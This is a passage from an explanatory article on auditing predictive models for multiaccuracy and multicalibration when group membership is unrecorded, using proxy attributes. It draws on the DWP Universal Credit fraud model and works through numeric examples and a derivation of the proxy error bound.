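# Auditing a Model's Errors Across Groups Whose Membership Was Never Recorded: Multicalibration with Proxy Attributes

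## What the audit is asked to find and what data it lacks

A fairness audit of a predictive model compares its predictions with what later happened, separately for different groups of people. Two standards for such audits are multiaccuracy, which requires predictions to be right on average in each of many overlapping groups, and multicalibration, which requires this at every level of the score. To check either one directly, the auditor has to know who belongs to which group, but this information often wasn't recorded. The auditor can then guess membership from other data and calculate the largest error in the true group that is consistent with all the available data. How often that error is small enough to act on is an open practical question.

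Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) faced this problem in 2024–25. New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, a machine-learning model has flagged requests that look fraudulent since May 2022, and a member of staff decides each flagged case. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model is about three times as effective as a random control sample at finding fraud risk. But an earlier internal analysis, described in Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

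DWP could not analyse the model's results by race because claimants may skip the equality questions, and fewer than 70% of those the model flagged gave a usable answer. DWP requires at least 70% to run the analysis. British equality law protects nine characteristics. DWP measured only age, because it had dates of birth, and found no direct proxies for the other eight.

A watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain looked into reports that the model disadvantaged certain nationalities, and closed the matter in August 2026. One reason given in IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) was that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. But a model with no nationality field can still flag one nationality more often through correlated inputs, and the department's figures for 2024–25 show that the model referred non-UK nationals more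 often than UK nationals. Staff then refused the two groups' referred requests at about the same rate. In October 2026 an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), did not include these rates and said the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. By November the department was testing an AI model to select claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

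### Notation and a worked example

*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem in notation that fits the DWP case well. X is the features on file for a case. Y is the outcome the model predicts, with 1 meaning that it happened (here, fraud) and 0 that it did not. The model turns X into a score f(X) between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that Y is 1.

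A group is a function g that equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Membership can depend on both recorded and unrecorded facts. Bharti and colleagues give the example of African Americans aged 40 or over with a credit score above 700, where the credit score is on file but race and age may not be. The group share, P(g), is the fraction of the audited population that belongs to the group.

A proxy ĝ is a guess at g that uses only X. It can be hard, which means it outputs yes or no, or soft, which means it outputs a probability. Lenders and health researchers often build proxies from names and addresses, but any informative feature can be used. In one of the paper's experiments, a survey question about giving birth in the past twelve months helped predict sex. The proxy error, err(ĝ), is the fraction of the whole population that a hard proxy misclassifies.

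In an invented example, a model scores 10,000 requests, giving each either 0.10 or 0.80. Staff review every request scored 0.80. The group has 1,000 members, so its share of the requests is 0.10. The proxy correctly identifies 800 of them, misses 200 and wrongly includes 300 non-members. That is 500 mistakes in 10,000 requests, a proxy error of 0.05.

| Score f | All requests | of which fraud | True group g | of which fraud | Proxy group ĝ | of which fraud |
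|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8,000 | 800 | 500 | 100 | 650 | 105 |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 500 | 300 | 450 | 280 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,100 | 385 |

A score is calibrated if, among cases with the same score, the outcome occurs at a rate equal to the score. Across all 10,000 requests, this model is calibrated exactly, because 10% of the requests scored 0.10 are fraudulent and 80% of those scored 0.80 are. If staff treated every 0.80 as fraud and every 0.10 as honest, they would be right 88% of the time. Within the group, however, 20% of the requests scored 0.10 are fraudulent, and only 60% of those scored 0.80 are. These rates come from the two columns for the true group, which the auditor does not have.

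### Two datasets that share only X

The auditor has an audit sample with model inputs X and true outcomes Y but no group labels. Someone else, perhaps a statistics office, has a reference sample with inputs and group labels but no outcomes. No dataset holds all three. Because both samples include X, a developer can fit a proxy ĝ on the reference sample, measure its error there, and give it to the auditor to use on the audit sample.

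These two samples still don't determine the fraud rate among the group's members. Take the 450 requests in the table that the proxy assigns to the group and the model scores at 0.80. In the audit sample, 280 of them were fraudulent. Suppose that, in the reference sample, 400 out of every 450 such people are members. If all 50 outsiders committed fraud, then 230 of the 400 members did, or 57.5%. If none of the outsiders did, then 280 of the members did, or 70%. The true figure in this example is 240, or 60%. Another 100 members with the same score are missing from these counts because the proxy places them outside the group.

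Bharti and colleagues assume that both samples come from the same population. An auditor who uses a general household survey to build a proxy for benefit claimants has to hope that this is approximately true.

Even the audit sample can be hard to get. DWP learns an outcome only when staff review a request, and it uses their refusal of the request as a stand-in for fraud. The department mixes a control group in with the flagged requests, without telling staff which is which. Without a control group or something similar, it would have no review outcomes for requests the model scored low, and nobody could check whether those scores were right.

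### Why the labels are missing

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, writes that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or their records are inconsistent. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), mentions job applicants who hide their gender when they apply to a field dominated by the other gender. The survey also lists legal obstacles. European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, religion and political opinion, and American lenders have to treat applicants fairly without collecting their race or sex. Bharti and colleagues add that health privacy rules can make such data inaccessible in American hospitals even when somebody holds it.

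Auditing only the people who answered can mislead because, as Tomar notes, whether a label is missing can depend on the group. If the members who most distrust the institution leave the question blank, those who answer are a poor sample of the group, and an audit of them can find no problem while the model does badly on the rest. DWP gives this as the reason for its 70% rule.

The law changed in both the European Union and the United States in 2026. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would suffice. Providers must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article gives the same permission, but no duty to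 test for bias, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI systems. High-risk providers do have a duty to test, which now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including access to public benefits, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In the United States, the change concerns disparate impact, which is liability for a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of it, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). The consumer finance regulator then removed it from the rules on credit discrimination in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued on 29 October to reverse the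 change, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

Under the European condition, a provider arguably has no right to collect the real labels unless a proxy audit would be inadequate. The quality of the proxy bounds therefore affects the provider's legal case for collecting them.

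### Bias, calibration and error rate

"The model fails this group" can mean several things, and a model can be guilty of one and innocent of another.

It can mean that the score is biased in the group, or too high or too low on average. In the table, members have an average score of 0.45, but 40% of their requests are fraudulent, so the model overstates their risk by 0.05.

It can mean that the score is miscalibrated there. Members with a score of 0.10 commit fraud at a rate of 0.20, while members with a score of 0.80 do so at a rate of 0.60. The average absolute gap between score and fraud rate is 0.15, three times the bias, because the two errors have opposite signs and partly cancel when the bias is computed.

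Or it can mean that decisions based on the score are wrong more often for members. This depends on the threshold staff choose as well as on the score. Of the 600 honest members, 200 (33%) have a score of 0.80 and so face a review. Among honest people outside the group, 200 of 7,000 (about 3%) face one.

That last gap would remain even if the scores were perfectly calibrated for everyone. If every score in the table stayed the same but outcomes matched the scores perfectly both inside and outside the group, the group would have 50 frauds among its 500 low scores and 400 among its 500 high ones. Of its 550 honest members, 100 (18%) would face a review, compared with 300 of the 7,050 honest people outside it (4%). An honest member would therefore still be more than four times as likely to face a review as an honest outsider. Staff would overlook a smaller share of the fraud inside the group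 (11%) than outside it (38%).

This happens because fraud is more common in this imaginary group (45% against about 22%). Half of its members have a high score, against one in six outsiders, so a larger share of its honest members have high scores too. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, equalizing their error rates usually requires another step, such as setting a separate cutoff for each group or deliberately making the scores worse.

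Whether calibration justifies unequal false positive rates depends on the use. Bharti and colleagues argue for calibration using the example of breast cancer screening. Older women are generally at higher risk, and a model forced to have the same false positive rate at every age might detect fewer of their cancers. Their argument seems right for a test meant to help the person tested. It is less obviously right for a fraud check, where a review only delays an honest claimant (by a median of one day, according to DWP), and she can fairly complain that people like her are delayed more often.

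DWP's own test was closer to calibration. For each group, the department compared how often the model referred people with how often staff confirmed the referrals, and saw it as a good sign when the two rates moved together. The model referred claimants in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, but staff confirmed a smaller share of those referrals. Scores that were too high for those age groups would produce this pattern. The department decided to keep using the model and retrain it.

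Multiaccuracy concerns bias and multicalibration concerns calibration. A clean result on both leaves the question of error rates open.

### When a bound is usable

A proxy audit produces an upper bound on the model's error in the true group. Bharti and colleagues propose setting a tolerance, α, in advance, then deploying the model if the bound is below α and pausing to try to improve it if the bound is above.

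Clearing a model this way is sound if the auditor has measured the proxy's error properly, since the true error cannot exceed the bound. Pausing a model because its bound is above the tolerance is harder to defend, because the bound grows with the proxy's mistakes as well as the model's. A faultless model can therefore fail the test if the proxy is poor. Suppose the tolerance is an average error of 0.05 per member and the bound is 0.60. If a perfectly calibrated model would have received a bound of 0.55 with the same proxy, nearly all of the 0.60 comes from the proxy, and the auditor has learned very little about the model. A bound of 1 per member gives no information about the model, because scores and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, so the average gap between them can never exceed 1.

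A bound is usable if it is low enough to clear the model, or if it is clearly higher than the bound a sound model would have received with the same proxy. A bound that high gives the people in charge a reason to stop the model.

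## How multiaccuracy and multicalibration audits work when groups are recorded

An auditor who has inputs, outcomes and group labels for the same people can measure a model's error in one group with simple arithmetic. The hard part is the number of groups, because groups overlap. A model can be right on average about women, about older claimants and about foreign nationals, yet badly wrong about older foreign women. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration therefore set requirements for many groups at once. Most of the theory concerns how to search a large collection of groups and how much data the search requires.

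### The definitions, with two overlapping groups

Write E[…] for the average over the whole audited population. Since g is 0 for everyone outside the group, E[g(f − Y)] adds up score minus outcome over the members only, then divides by the size of the whole population. A model f is multiaccurate on a collection of groups, with tolerance α, if every group g in the collection satisfies

|E[g(f − Y)]| ≤ α.

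Multicalibration applies the same test at each score level v and adds up the results:

Σᵥ |E[g · 1{f = v} · (v − Y)]| ≤ α,

where 1{f = v} equals 1 for cases with score v and 0 for the rest. The left-hand side is the group's expected calibration error, weighted by the group's size. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), by Collina and colleagues, uses this form. A model that passes it is also multiaccurate with the same tolerance, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in the multiaccuracy formula and cannot in this one.

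Both formulas give size-weighted violations. Dividing either by the group share P(g) gives the per-member violation, the average error for a member of the group.

In the earlier example of 10,000 imaginary benefit requests, A is the group of 1,000 people. A second group, B, has 2,000 members, 400 of whom also belong to A.

| Score f | Group A | of which fraud | Group B | of which fraud | In both | of which fraud |
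|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 500 | 100 | 1,500 | 210 | 200 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 500 | 300 | 500 | 340 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 550 | 400 | 160 |

A's bias of 0.05 and calibration error of 0.15, worked out earlier, are per-member figures. Multiplying them by A's share of 0.10 gives size-weighted violations of 0.005 and 0.015.

In B the model predicts 150 + 400 = 550 frauds and there are 550, so the bias is zero. But the model predicts 60 too few at the low score and 60 too many at the high one, so the size-weighted calibration error is 120/10,000, or 0.012. On B, the model therefore passes a multiaccuracy test at any tolerance but fails a multicalibration test at 0.01.

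B's calibration error per member is 0.06, less than half of A's. The size-weighted calibration errors of the two groups are close only because B is twice as large as A.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration with a per-member tolerance, and had to add a floor γ (gamma) on the share of every group in the collection. Without a floor, any model could fail because of its errors on a group of three people. Weighting each group's error by the group's size removes the need for a floor, since a tiny group can hardly move the total. Derhake, Devic and colleagues, in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, defend size-weighting because nobody can reliably detect a violation in a group that almost never appears in the data. But with a size-weighted tolerance of 0.01, a model passes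 on a group with a share of 0.01 however wrong its predictions are for that group's members.

### Why the collection has to be large, and why it can't contain everything

An audit that checks only a few groups can miss errors in their intersections. Suppose half of all claimants are over 40, half of each age group are married, and the model gives everyone a score of 0.50. The fraud rate is 70% among older married people and younger single people, and 30% among everyone else. It therefore averages 50% among older, younger, married and single claimants, and the model is perfectly calibrated for each of these four groups. But its score is off by 0.20 in every combination of age and marital status.

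Kearns and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). They studied it for parity, which compares how often a model makes a positive decision about each group, but the arithmetic is the same. Their later experiments, summarised in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), found that common methods for making models fair often satisfied the test for single attributes but left substantial violations in the intersections.

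Requiring a model to be accurate for every possible group is too strict. The people who turned out to be fraudsters are a group, and any model that gave them scores below 1 underestimated fraud in that group. An auditor who looks for groups after seeing the outcomes will always find some that did better or worse than predicted, many of them only by chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to groups that a simple rule could have picked out from the data on file, such as combinations of four attributes or the branches of a small decision tree. The collection can still be very large, since 50 yes-or-no attributes give about 3.7 million combinations of four attribute values.

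### Finding the worst group is a learning problem

For a given model, each case has a residual, f − Y. An honest request scored 0.80 has a residual of 0.80, and a fraudulent one with the same score has a residual of −0.20. To find the group with the largest bias, the auditor needs a membership rule that picks out cases whose positive and negative residuals do not cancel out. This is ordinary supervised learning with the residual as the label.

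Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, use this to define an audit. The auditor runs a learning algorithm on a sample of cases and their residuals, obtains a function h, and checks whether E[h(f − Y)] exceeds the tolerance. They used two ordinary algorithms, ridge regression (a form of linear regression) and decision trees. A pass means only that the chosen algorithm didn't find a violation, and a better algorithm might still find a group that it missed.

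How good such an algorithm can be is a question about weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means that we don't assume any rule in the class fits the labels well. "Weak" means that if some rule in the class correlates with the labels to a given degree, the learner only has to return something that correlates with them to a smaller but still useful degree. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that achieving multicalibration on a class of groups is as hard as weak agnostic learning of that class, up to polynomial factors.

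One direction of the proof starts from a model that violates calibration in some group. That group's membership rule correlates with suitably constructed labels, so a weak agnostic learner will find an error to correct. The other direction starts from an arbitrary learning problem and treats its labels as outcomes. A multicalibrated predictor has no systematic error in any group of the class, so its predictions must capture any correlation between those groups and the labels, and therefore solve the learning problem.

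In the worst case, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an audit's running time must grow as some power of the number of groups, so no algorithm can efficiently audit an exponentially large class. Kearns and colleagues proved a matching equivalence for auditing parity.

Auditing can still be hard when the groups are simple and the data are well behaved. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) study the problem of finding the group with the largest parity violation, where each group has the form "the weighted sum of a person's features is above zero" and the features follow a standard normal distribution. If Learning With Errors (solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors) is as hard as cryptographers assume, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to find a group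 whose violation is even a modest fraction of the largest one.

Their result is about parity, but it also applies to multiaccuracy. They maximise |P(g)·P(Y = 1) − P(Y = 1 and g = 1)|, which equals the size-weighted bias in g of a model that gives everybody the overall average as a score. An auditor who could always find the group with the largest size-weighted bias could therefore solve their problem too.

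Okoroafor (2026) shows in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that a model's multicalibration error can be NP-hard to approximate, even if the auditor has a perfect tool for finding the best-correlated rule in a class. This means that no efficient method is likely to exist. The difficulty arises because multicalibration error uses the absolute value of a group's error at each score level, and the auditor doesn't know in advance which errors are positive and which are negative. With m score levels there are 2ᵐ possible sign patterns, and the exact method runs the tool once for each, so 20 levels require about a million runs.

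Looking for the worst group separately at each score level takes only 2m runs. For some classes, it is therefore easier to train a multicalibrated model than to compute how far someone else's model is from multicalibration, which is the task a regulator faces.

A computer can check a short list of groups, such as those defined by DWP's nine protected characteristics or a few hundred combinations of them, at each score level in seconds. The hardness results apply only when the auditor wants protection for every group that a flexible rule could describe.

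### Correcting the model, and why its squared error falls

An auditor can use the same search to repair a model. The auditor finds the group and score level with the largest size-weighted gap, shifts those scores by the average error there, and repeats until no gap exceeds the tolerance. In the example, the collection contains A, B and the whole population, and the auditor stops when every gap is at most 0.005.

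| Round | Cases patched | Number | Old score | New score | Size-weighted gap before | Fall in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A at 0.80 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.00200 |
| 2 | Everyone still at 0.80 | 1,500 | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.010 | 0.00067 |
| 3 | B at 0.10 | 1,500 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.006 | 0.00024 |
| 4 | Everyone still at 0.10 | 6,500 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

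Round 2 corrects an error that round 1 introduced. The population as a whole was calibrated at 0.80, but only because A's low fraud rate offset a higher rate among everyone else. Once round 1 moves A's members to 0.60, 1,300 of the 1,500 people left at 0.80 are fraudsters (about 87%), so 0.80 is too low.

The loop eventually ends, even though a patch can cause new violations, because each patch lowers the squared error. Suppose the scores in a cell are too high by d on average. Subtracting d from each score changes the cell's mean squared error from the average of (f − Y)² to the average of (f − d − Y)². This expands to the old value minus 2d·d plus d², so the error falls by exactly d².

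Patching a gap of d in a cell that holds a fraction s of the population lowers the mean squared error by s·d². If the rule patches only gaps with s·|d| above 0.005, each round lowers the error by at least 0.005², because s is at most 1. The model's mean squared error started at 0.104 and can't go below zero, so the loop must stop within 4,160 rounds, and in this case it stopped after four.

The calibration error falls from 0.015 to about 0.0045 in A and from 0.012 to 0.004 in B. The 200 people who belong to both groups and started with a score of 0.10 now have a score of 0.14, but 30% of their requests are fraudulent, so their scores are still 0.16 too low. Because they make up only 2% of the population, their size-weighted gap is 0.0032, which is too small for the loop to correct. Adding the intersection of A and B to the collection would not have changed this.

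Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a general version. For the simpler multiaccuracy loop with per-member tolerance α and smallest group share γ, each patch reduces squared error by on the order of γα², so the number of patches is at most on the order of 1/(α²γ). They also show that a model can be made multicalibrated with almost no increase in squared error, and that if the correction changes the scores a lot, it improves them.

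Kim and colleagues give a version for multiaccuracy, Multiaccuracy Boost, that needs only query access to the original model and a fairly small labelled sample. It splits the cases into those the original model scored above one half and the rest. In each round it runs the learning algorithm on each part and on all the cases together, then uses the result that correlates best with the residual to scale the scores up or down. The split limits how much a correction can harm groups for which the model was already accurate.

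They tested it on recognising gender from photographs, a partly simulated medical diagnosis task and predicting income. Accuracy improved for minority groups even though the algorithm was never given group membership, as long as other features in the audit data correlated with it. This is encouraging for anyone without group labels, but the improvement depends on that correlation, and only someone with group labels can confirm the improvement.

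### How much data an audit needs

An audit of one recorded group is limited by ordinary sampling error. Suppose an audit sample contains 100 members of a group, half with a score of 0.10 and half with 0.80. Even if the scores are exactly right, the measured bias per member has a standard error of about 0.035, so a true bias of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 members, the standard error falls to 0.011. If the group makes up 1% of the population, finding 1,000 members takes a random sample of about 100,000 people.

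Guarantees about decisions also weaken as groups get smaller. Kim and colleagues show that multiaccuracy can limit how often a model misclassifies members of a group if some test in the class closely tracks the true outcomes there. The error rate in the group is then at most 2(α + τ)/γ, where τ (tau) measures how far that test is from the outcomes. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% in a group with a share of γ = 0.01 requires α + τ to be at most 0.0005.

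Building a model that is calibrated for every group at once takes more data. Collina and colleagues determined how much, up to logarithmic factors. For a size-weighted calibration error of ε (epsilon), calibration over the whole population takes about 1/ε² cases, and multicalibration takes about 1/ε³. At ε = 0.05, leaving out constants, that is 400 cases for calibration and 8,000 for multicalibration. When translated to the same error measure, the guarantee for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original algorithm requires about 1/ε⁷ cases, or more than a billion.

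The higher sample requirement applies when the number of groups may grow as the tolerance shrinks. If the list of groups is fixed, one can divide people by their exact combination of memberships and estimate the outcome rate in each part, and the number of samples needed again grows as 1/ε². But each group added to the list can double the number of parts, so this is worthwhile only for short lists.

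The number of cases needed rises again if the model has to predict more than an average. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, give the example of hospital stays, where a planner may want the expected length, its variance and its skewness. Calibrating all three together takes about 1/ε⁵ cases.

Checking a finished model is a separate problem, and Okoroafor gives rates for it. An auditor with enough computing power needs at most about (d + m)/ε² cases, where m is the number of score levels and d is the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible its membership rules are. More flexible rules and more score levels both raise this limit, but their effects add rather than multiply.

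Using many score levels can also make a perfect model fail an audit. A neural network rarely gives exactly the same score to many people, so auditors usually sort scores into bins, often ten of equal width. If a group of 100 members is spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds only ten people. Even with a perfect model, the observed fraud rate among ten people with a true probability of 0.45 will be 40% or 50% at best, and often 30% or 60%. The audit takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of canceling out. On average, the perfect model would get a calibration error of about 0.10 per member, twice a tolerance of 0.05. Taking the worst of many groups raises the figure further, because the worst group is likely to be one with large chance gaps.

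Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, tested this by writing simulations of peer review and corporate default in which the exact probability of every outcome can be computed. They estimated the multicalibration error of those exact probabilities, whose true value is zero, over about 50 groups and ten bins. In both simulations, the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried and fell towards zero as the samples grew.

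A raw calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the error a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same amount of data. One remedy is to measure the error relative to chance variation. In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) take the largest accumulated gap between outcomes and scores over any range of scores, and divide it by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. In a large sample, a calibrated model gets about 1.6 on average. They point out that an error of 0.05 may be 20 of these units in one dataset, which is strong evidence of miscalibration, and 2 in another, which could easily be chance. An auditor needs the scaled error to judge whether the miscalibration is real, and the raw error to judge whether it is big enough to matter to the people affected.

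An auditor who can choose which cases to put to the model may need fewer cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, describe an auditor who sends selected inputs to the model's owner and learns "bias probes", functions that compare how the model treats members of different groups. Their method estimates the largest difference in average output between any two groups, without reconstructing the model. A variant still works when the owner falsifies some answers to hide a disparity, if the chance of a false answer is below one half.

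Choosing queries to the model carefully helps with auditing parity, which depends only on the model's outputs. A calibration audit also needs the actual outcomes, which querying the model doesn't provide.

### A distance that nobody can measure

The size-weighted violation measures how wrong the model is in its worst group. A developer may care more about how much the scores would have to change to make the model perfectly multicalibrated. Derhake and colleagues call the smallest such change, averaged over the population, the distance to multicalibration, and show that in some cases it cannot be estimated, even roughly, from any finite amount of data.

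Their example has three equally common types of people. One group contains types 1 and 2, and the other contains types 2 and 3. The true probabilities of the outcome are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 for types 1, 2 and 3, and the model predicts 0.5 for everyone. The average outcome in each group is also 0.5, so the model is perfectly multicalibrated and its distance is zero.

If the true probability for type 3 rises from 0.8 to 0.8001, the average in the second group becomes 0.50005, and the model is no longer perfect. Within a group of two types, a calibrated model gives either each type its true probability or both types the group's average. Type 2 is in both groups, and its prediction can't match both averages now that the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.50005. It must therefore get its true probability of 0.2, which forces the true probabilities for the other types as well. The distance from the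 model to the nearest perfect one rises from zero to just over 0.3.

To tell these two worlds apart, an auditor has to distinguish 0.8 from 0.8001, and the difference could be even smaller. For any sample size, some difference is too small to detect, yet the answer still changes by 0.3 between the two worlds.

The size-weighted violation doesn't have this problem. In the example, it rises from zero to about 0.00003, as one would hope. But it doesn't measure how much the scores must change to repair the model. Derhake and colleagues construct cases in which a model's worst-group error is very small, yet halving it would require large changes to the scores.

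They propose measuring the distance to a model that is calibrated on all the groups and all their intersections. In the example, the two groups intersect only in type 2, for which a score of 0.5 is wrong, so the distance is about 0.3 in both worlds and the jump disappears. An auditor can estimate this distance when there are only a few groups. With many groups, there may be too many intersections to sample, and the auditor may be unable to tell a distance of 0 from a distance of 0.5 with any reasonable amount of data.

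I don't expect this to matter much for most audits, since an auditor who wants to know whether the model is inaccurate for a group can use the violation itself.

### What happened when people tried it

By 2024 researchers had studied the theory of the correction algorithms for years but had done few systematic tests. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the algorithms more than 45,000 times. They used five tabular datasets about people or loans, two text datasets and two image datasets, and defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups in each. They compared models as trained, models with a standard calibration fix applied to the whole population, and models corrected with either the original multicalibration algorithm or a newer family of algorithms based on a game between two learning algorithms.

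The table gives the worst group's calibration error per member on a medical spending survey of about 11,000 people. Isotonic regression is a standard fix that refits the mapping from scores to probabilities without using group membership.

| Model | As trained | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm | Newer algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
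| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

Neural networks and logistic regression, which tend to be calibrated already, showed no gain distinguishable from noise. Badly calibrated models gained a lot, and for naive Bayes the simple fix achieved most of the gain. The original algorithm has the same error and accuracy in every row (its accuracy is 83.5%, against 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network). Hansen and colleagues allowed up to 100% of the training data to be reserved for the correction, so these results are probably the same because the best setting left no data for training the underlying model.

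This differs greatly from the theorem that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. The theorem assumes enough data for every step. In practice, data used for the correction is unavailable for training the model, and with too little data the correction fits noise.

Results were better on images and text, where data were plentiful. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. The simple fix still sometimes did better. On a set of online comments, the simple fix reduced a small language model's error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the original algorithm reduced it only to 0.043.

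The largest model in these experiments had only 90 million parameters, so the results are dated, but the practical lesson for auditors probably still holds. Good overall calibration is a reason to expect reasonable calibration in large, ordinary groups, but auditors still need to check the groups themselves, since even the well-calibrated models in the table were off by more than 0.08 in their worst group.

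Meta has since put multicalibration into production with MCGrad, which Tax and colleagues describe. They argue that companies had ignored the earlier algorithms partly because users had to define every group in advance. MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country.

MCGrad trains a series of small decision trees to correct the model, and gives them the model's own score as an extra feature. A branch can then select a group at a particular score level, such as adults in this country with a score above 0.7, so the same trees both find the groups with errors and correct their scores. Because the corrections change the scores, MCGrad repeats the process with the new scores as input until the error on held-out data stops falling. If the first round increases that error, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged.

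On 11 public datasets, MCGrad cut the noise-scaled multicalibration error by an average of 56% over a very large set of automatically generated groups, compared with 1.4% for the original algorithm. On a short list of groups defined in advance, MCGrad cut the error by 54% and the original algorithm by 36%, although only the original algorithm was given the list. MCGrad ran for 20 rounds or more on the largest datasets, and stopping after the first round left more than twice as much error on six of the 11 datasets.

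In live tests on 27 Meta models, it beat a standard calibration method on 24. On another 120 models, it improved overall calibration for 86% of them. These production figures describe performance over all users, so they don't show which groups gained.

MCGrad does not require users to list groups, but it still needs the features that define them. If nobody recorded age, its trees can identify older users only through other features that correlate with age.

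## How a proxy yields an upper bound on the hidden violation

An auditor without group labels can run both audits on the proxy group. In the example of 10,000 benefit requests, the proxy puts 1,100 in the group. The model predicts 425 frauds among them, and the actual number is 385, so the size-weighted bias is 40/10,000, or 0.004. The model predicts 40 too few frauds at the low score and 80 too many at the high one, so the size-weighted calibration error is 120/10,000, or 0.012. The true group's figures are 0.005 and 0.015, but the auditor can't see them. Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how far the true group's figures can exceed the proxy group's.

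### The derivation

Write AE(g) for the size-weighted bias in a group, |E[g(f − Y)]|, and ECE(g) for its size-weighted calibration error. The proof begins by adding and subtracting the proxy's version of the bias:

E[g(f − Y)] = E[ĝ(f − Y)] + E[(g − ĝ)(f − Y)].

The auditor can compute the first term on the right. The second term, the remainder, depends only on people the proxy misclassifies, since g − ĝ is 1 for a member it leaves out, −1 for a non-member it includes, and 0 for everyone else.

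The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values (the triangle inequality), so

AE(g) ≤ AE(ĝ) + |E[(g − ĝ)(f − Y)]|.

Positive and negative errors may partly cancel inside the remainder, but the auditor doesn't know whether they do. Taking the absolute value of each person's error removes any cancellation and can only make the total larger:

|E[(g − ĝ)(f − Y)]| ≤ E[|g − ĝ| · |f − Y|].

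There are two ways to limit the right-hand side. Scores and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, so |f − Y| is at most 1, and the whole expression is at most E[|g − ĝ|], which is the proxy error err(ĝ). Alternatively, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average of (g − ĝ)² is again err(ĝ), because the square is 1 for misread people and 0 for the rest. The average of (f − Y)² is the model's mean squared error, MSE(f). Both limits hold, so the auditor can use the smaller:

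F = min(err(ĝ), √(MSE(f) · err(ĝ)))

AE(g) ≤ AE(ĝ) + F.

In the example, err(ĝ) is 0.05 and MSE(f) is 0.104. The square root is 0.072, so F is 0.05 and the bound on the bias is 0.054, about eleven times the true value of 0.005. To see where the slack comes from, suppose the 500 misread requests look like this:

| Misread requests | Score | Number | of which fraud | Total of score minus outcome | Total absolute error |
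|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members the proxy missed | 0.10 | 100 | 20 | −10 | 26 |
| Members the proxy missed | 0.80 | 100 | 60 | +20 | 44 |
| Outsiders it included | 0.10 | 250 | 25 | 0 | 45 |
| Outsiders it included | 0.80 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 16 |

The true remainder is 10/10,000, or 0.001. Ignoring cancellation raises it to 131/10,000, or about 0.013. Assuming that the model is off by a full point for every misread person raises it to 0.05. This last step adds the most, but the auditor takes it because the two samples don't contain this table.

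The argument for calibration error is the same, applied at each score level and then added up. At each level, the gap for the true group is at most the gap for the proxy group plus the total absolute error of the misread people with that score. Each misread person has only one score, so adding up the levels counts each of them once. F therefore enters the bound once, however many score levels there are:

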